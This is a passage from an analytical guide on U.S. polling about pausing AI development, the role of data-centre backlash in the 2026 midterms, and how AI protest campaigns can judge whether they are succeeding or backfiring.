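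*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports the shift among Republican candidates. That shift is a stronger sign of a campaign's effect than a statement from a Democrat who already disliked the industry, because the Republicans had to weigh their voters' views against those of a president who supported construction.

In its first year, a new group may have only membership and press coverage to report. That is fine as long as it treats them as means to an end. If membership doubles every year but no legislator changes position, the group should ask whether it is recruiting people legislators care about.

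### What Americans say about a pause

Most Americans say they support a pause, but the wording of the question matters. In a summer 2025 poll of 1,509 adults, reported in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% favoured a pause, until regulation was stronger, on AI that could outperform people at most tasks. Another 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. The question said that "some experts have proposed" the pause but included no arguments against it.

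Eight in ten voters chose a careful approach that managed AI's risks over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*. This doesn't show that voters support a pause, because a company can call its work careful and keep training.

In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar bill. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, and that 63% of Republicans supported it. Since the bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, the result can't show which part people liked. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A month later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed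 companies building superintelligent AI.

Later in September, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, about a quarter thought it was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. In May, 71% had said "too fast" in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two pollsters reached different people, so the lower figure in September doesn't show that concern fell.

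The same caution applies to longer comparisons. *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), compiled by the advocacy group Public Citizen, includes the 2023 and March 2026 polls in the table.

| Date | Pollster | Position that people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | YouGov | Slow down AI development | 72% |
| July–August 2025 | Verasight | Pause until regulation is stronger | 67% |
| March 2026 | Ipsos | AI development needs to slow | 66% |
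| May 2026 | Economist/YouGov | AI is moving too fast | 71% |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress | The Sanders-Casar bill | 68% |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

About seven in ten voters already wanted AI to slow down when PauseAI was a few months old, so protest groups can't claim to have created this majority. There is also little sign they have enlarged it.

Polls that repeat the same question over time are more informative. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in about a year (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). The share of workers who worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete rose 7 points in a year to 27% (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). But experience of AI at work or news of layoffs, rather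 than protest, could explain both increases.

Small changes in poll results may be due to chance. AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points, so two polls of that size would have to differ by about 4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A question asked for the first time can't show a change. *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*, in Popular Science, describes a survey that has tracked Americans' fears since 2014 but had no question about AI until 2026.

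### How much voters care

People can support a pause without letting it affect their vote. In an October 2026 NBC News poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Yet in the exit polls, a majority called them a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Both results can be true, because a voter can name only one issue as the most important but can call several major. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues.

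Researchers and journalists disagree about whether the issue won votes. The Conversation's August survey of 1,000 adults found that opponents of data centres favoured Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%. The link held after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics, though some people may have adopted their party's view of data centres rather than chosen a party because of it. But Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Democrats had less to gain from the issue because Republicans had also turned against data centres.

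AI campaigners should be especially careful about claiming these voters. When The Conversation's researchers asked people to give their reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry.

### Signs of failure and backfire

A campaign is failing if people join after each alarming news story but don't attend its events. If 1,000 people sign up and 50 attend an event in the next six months, the group should plan around the 50. Other bad signs are legislators who repeat the campaign's slogan but won't sponsor its bill, and companies that offer meetings but won't discuss model training.

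Organisers can miss these signs if they keep redefining success. A group could avoid this by writing down in advance what it expects to win and by when. For example, Stop the AI Race could set a date by which the head of at least one major company should have made the promise the group wants, and decide now what it will change if none has.

A claim that a protest backfired also needs a comparison, because it says the protest made things worse. Suppose support for a pause falls from 65% to 60% among people who heard about a blockade, but stays at 65% among those who didn't. The blockade may have lowered support by 5 points in the first group. If support falls equally in both groups, something else probably caused the drop.

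The gap between the parties is also worth watching. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. One poll can't show whether protest widened that gap. But if Republican concern drops after a series of protests featuring Democratic politicians, a campaign that needs Republican votes in Congress has a problem, even if its crowds are growing.

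National polls are too broad to pick up some kinds of damage. A legislator who used to meet the group may stop returning its calls, or an engineer who agreed with it may no longer want colleagues to know. Organisers can ask such people what changed their minds, and will get more honest answers if someone from outside the group asks.
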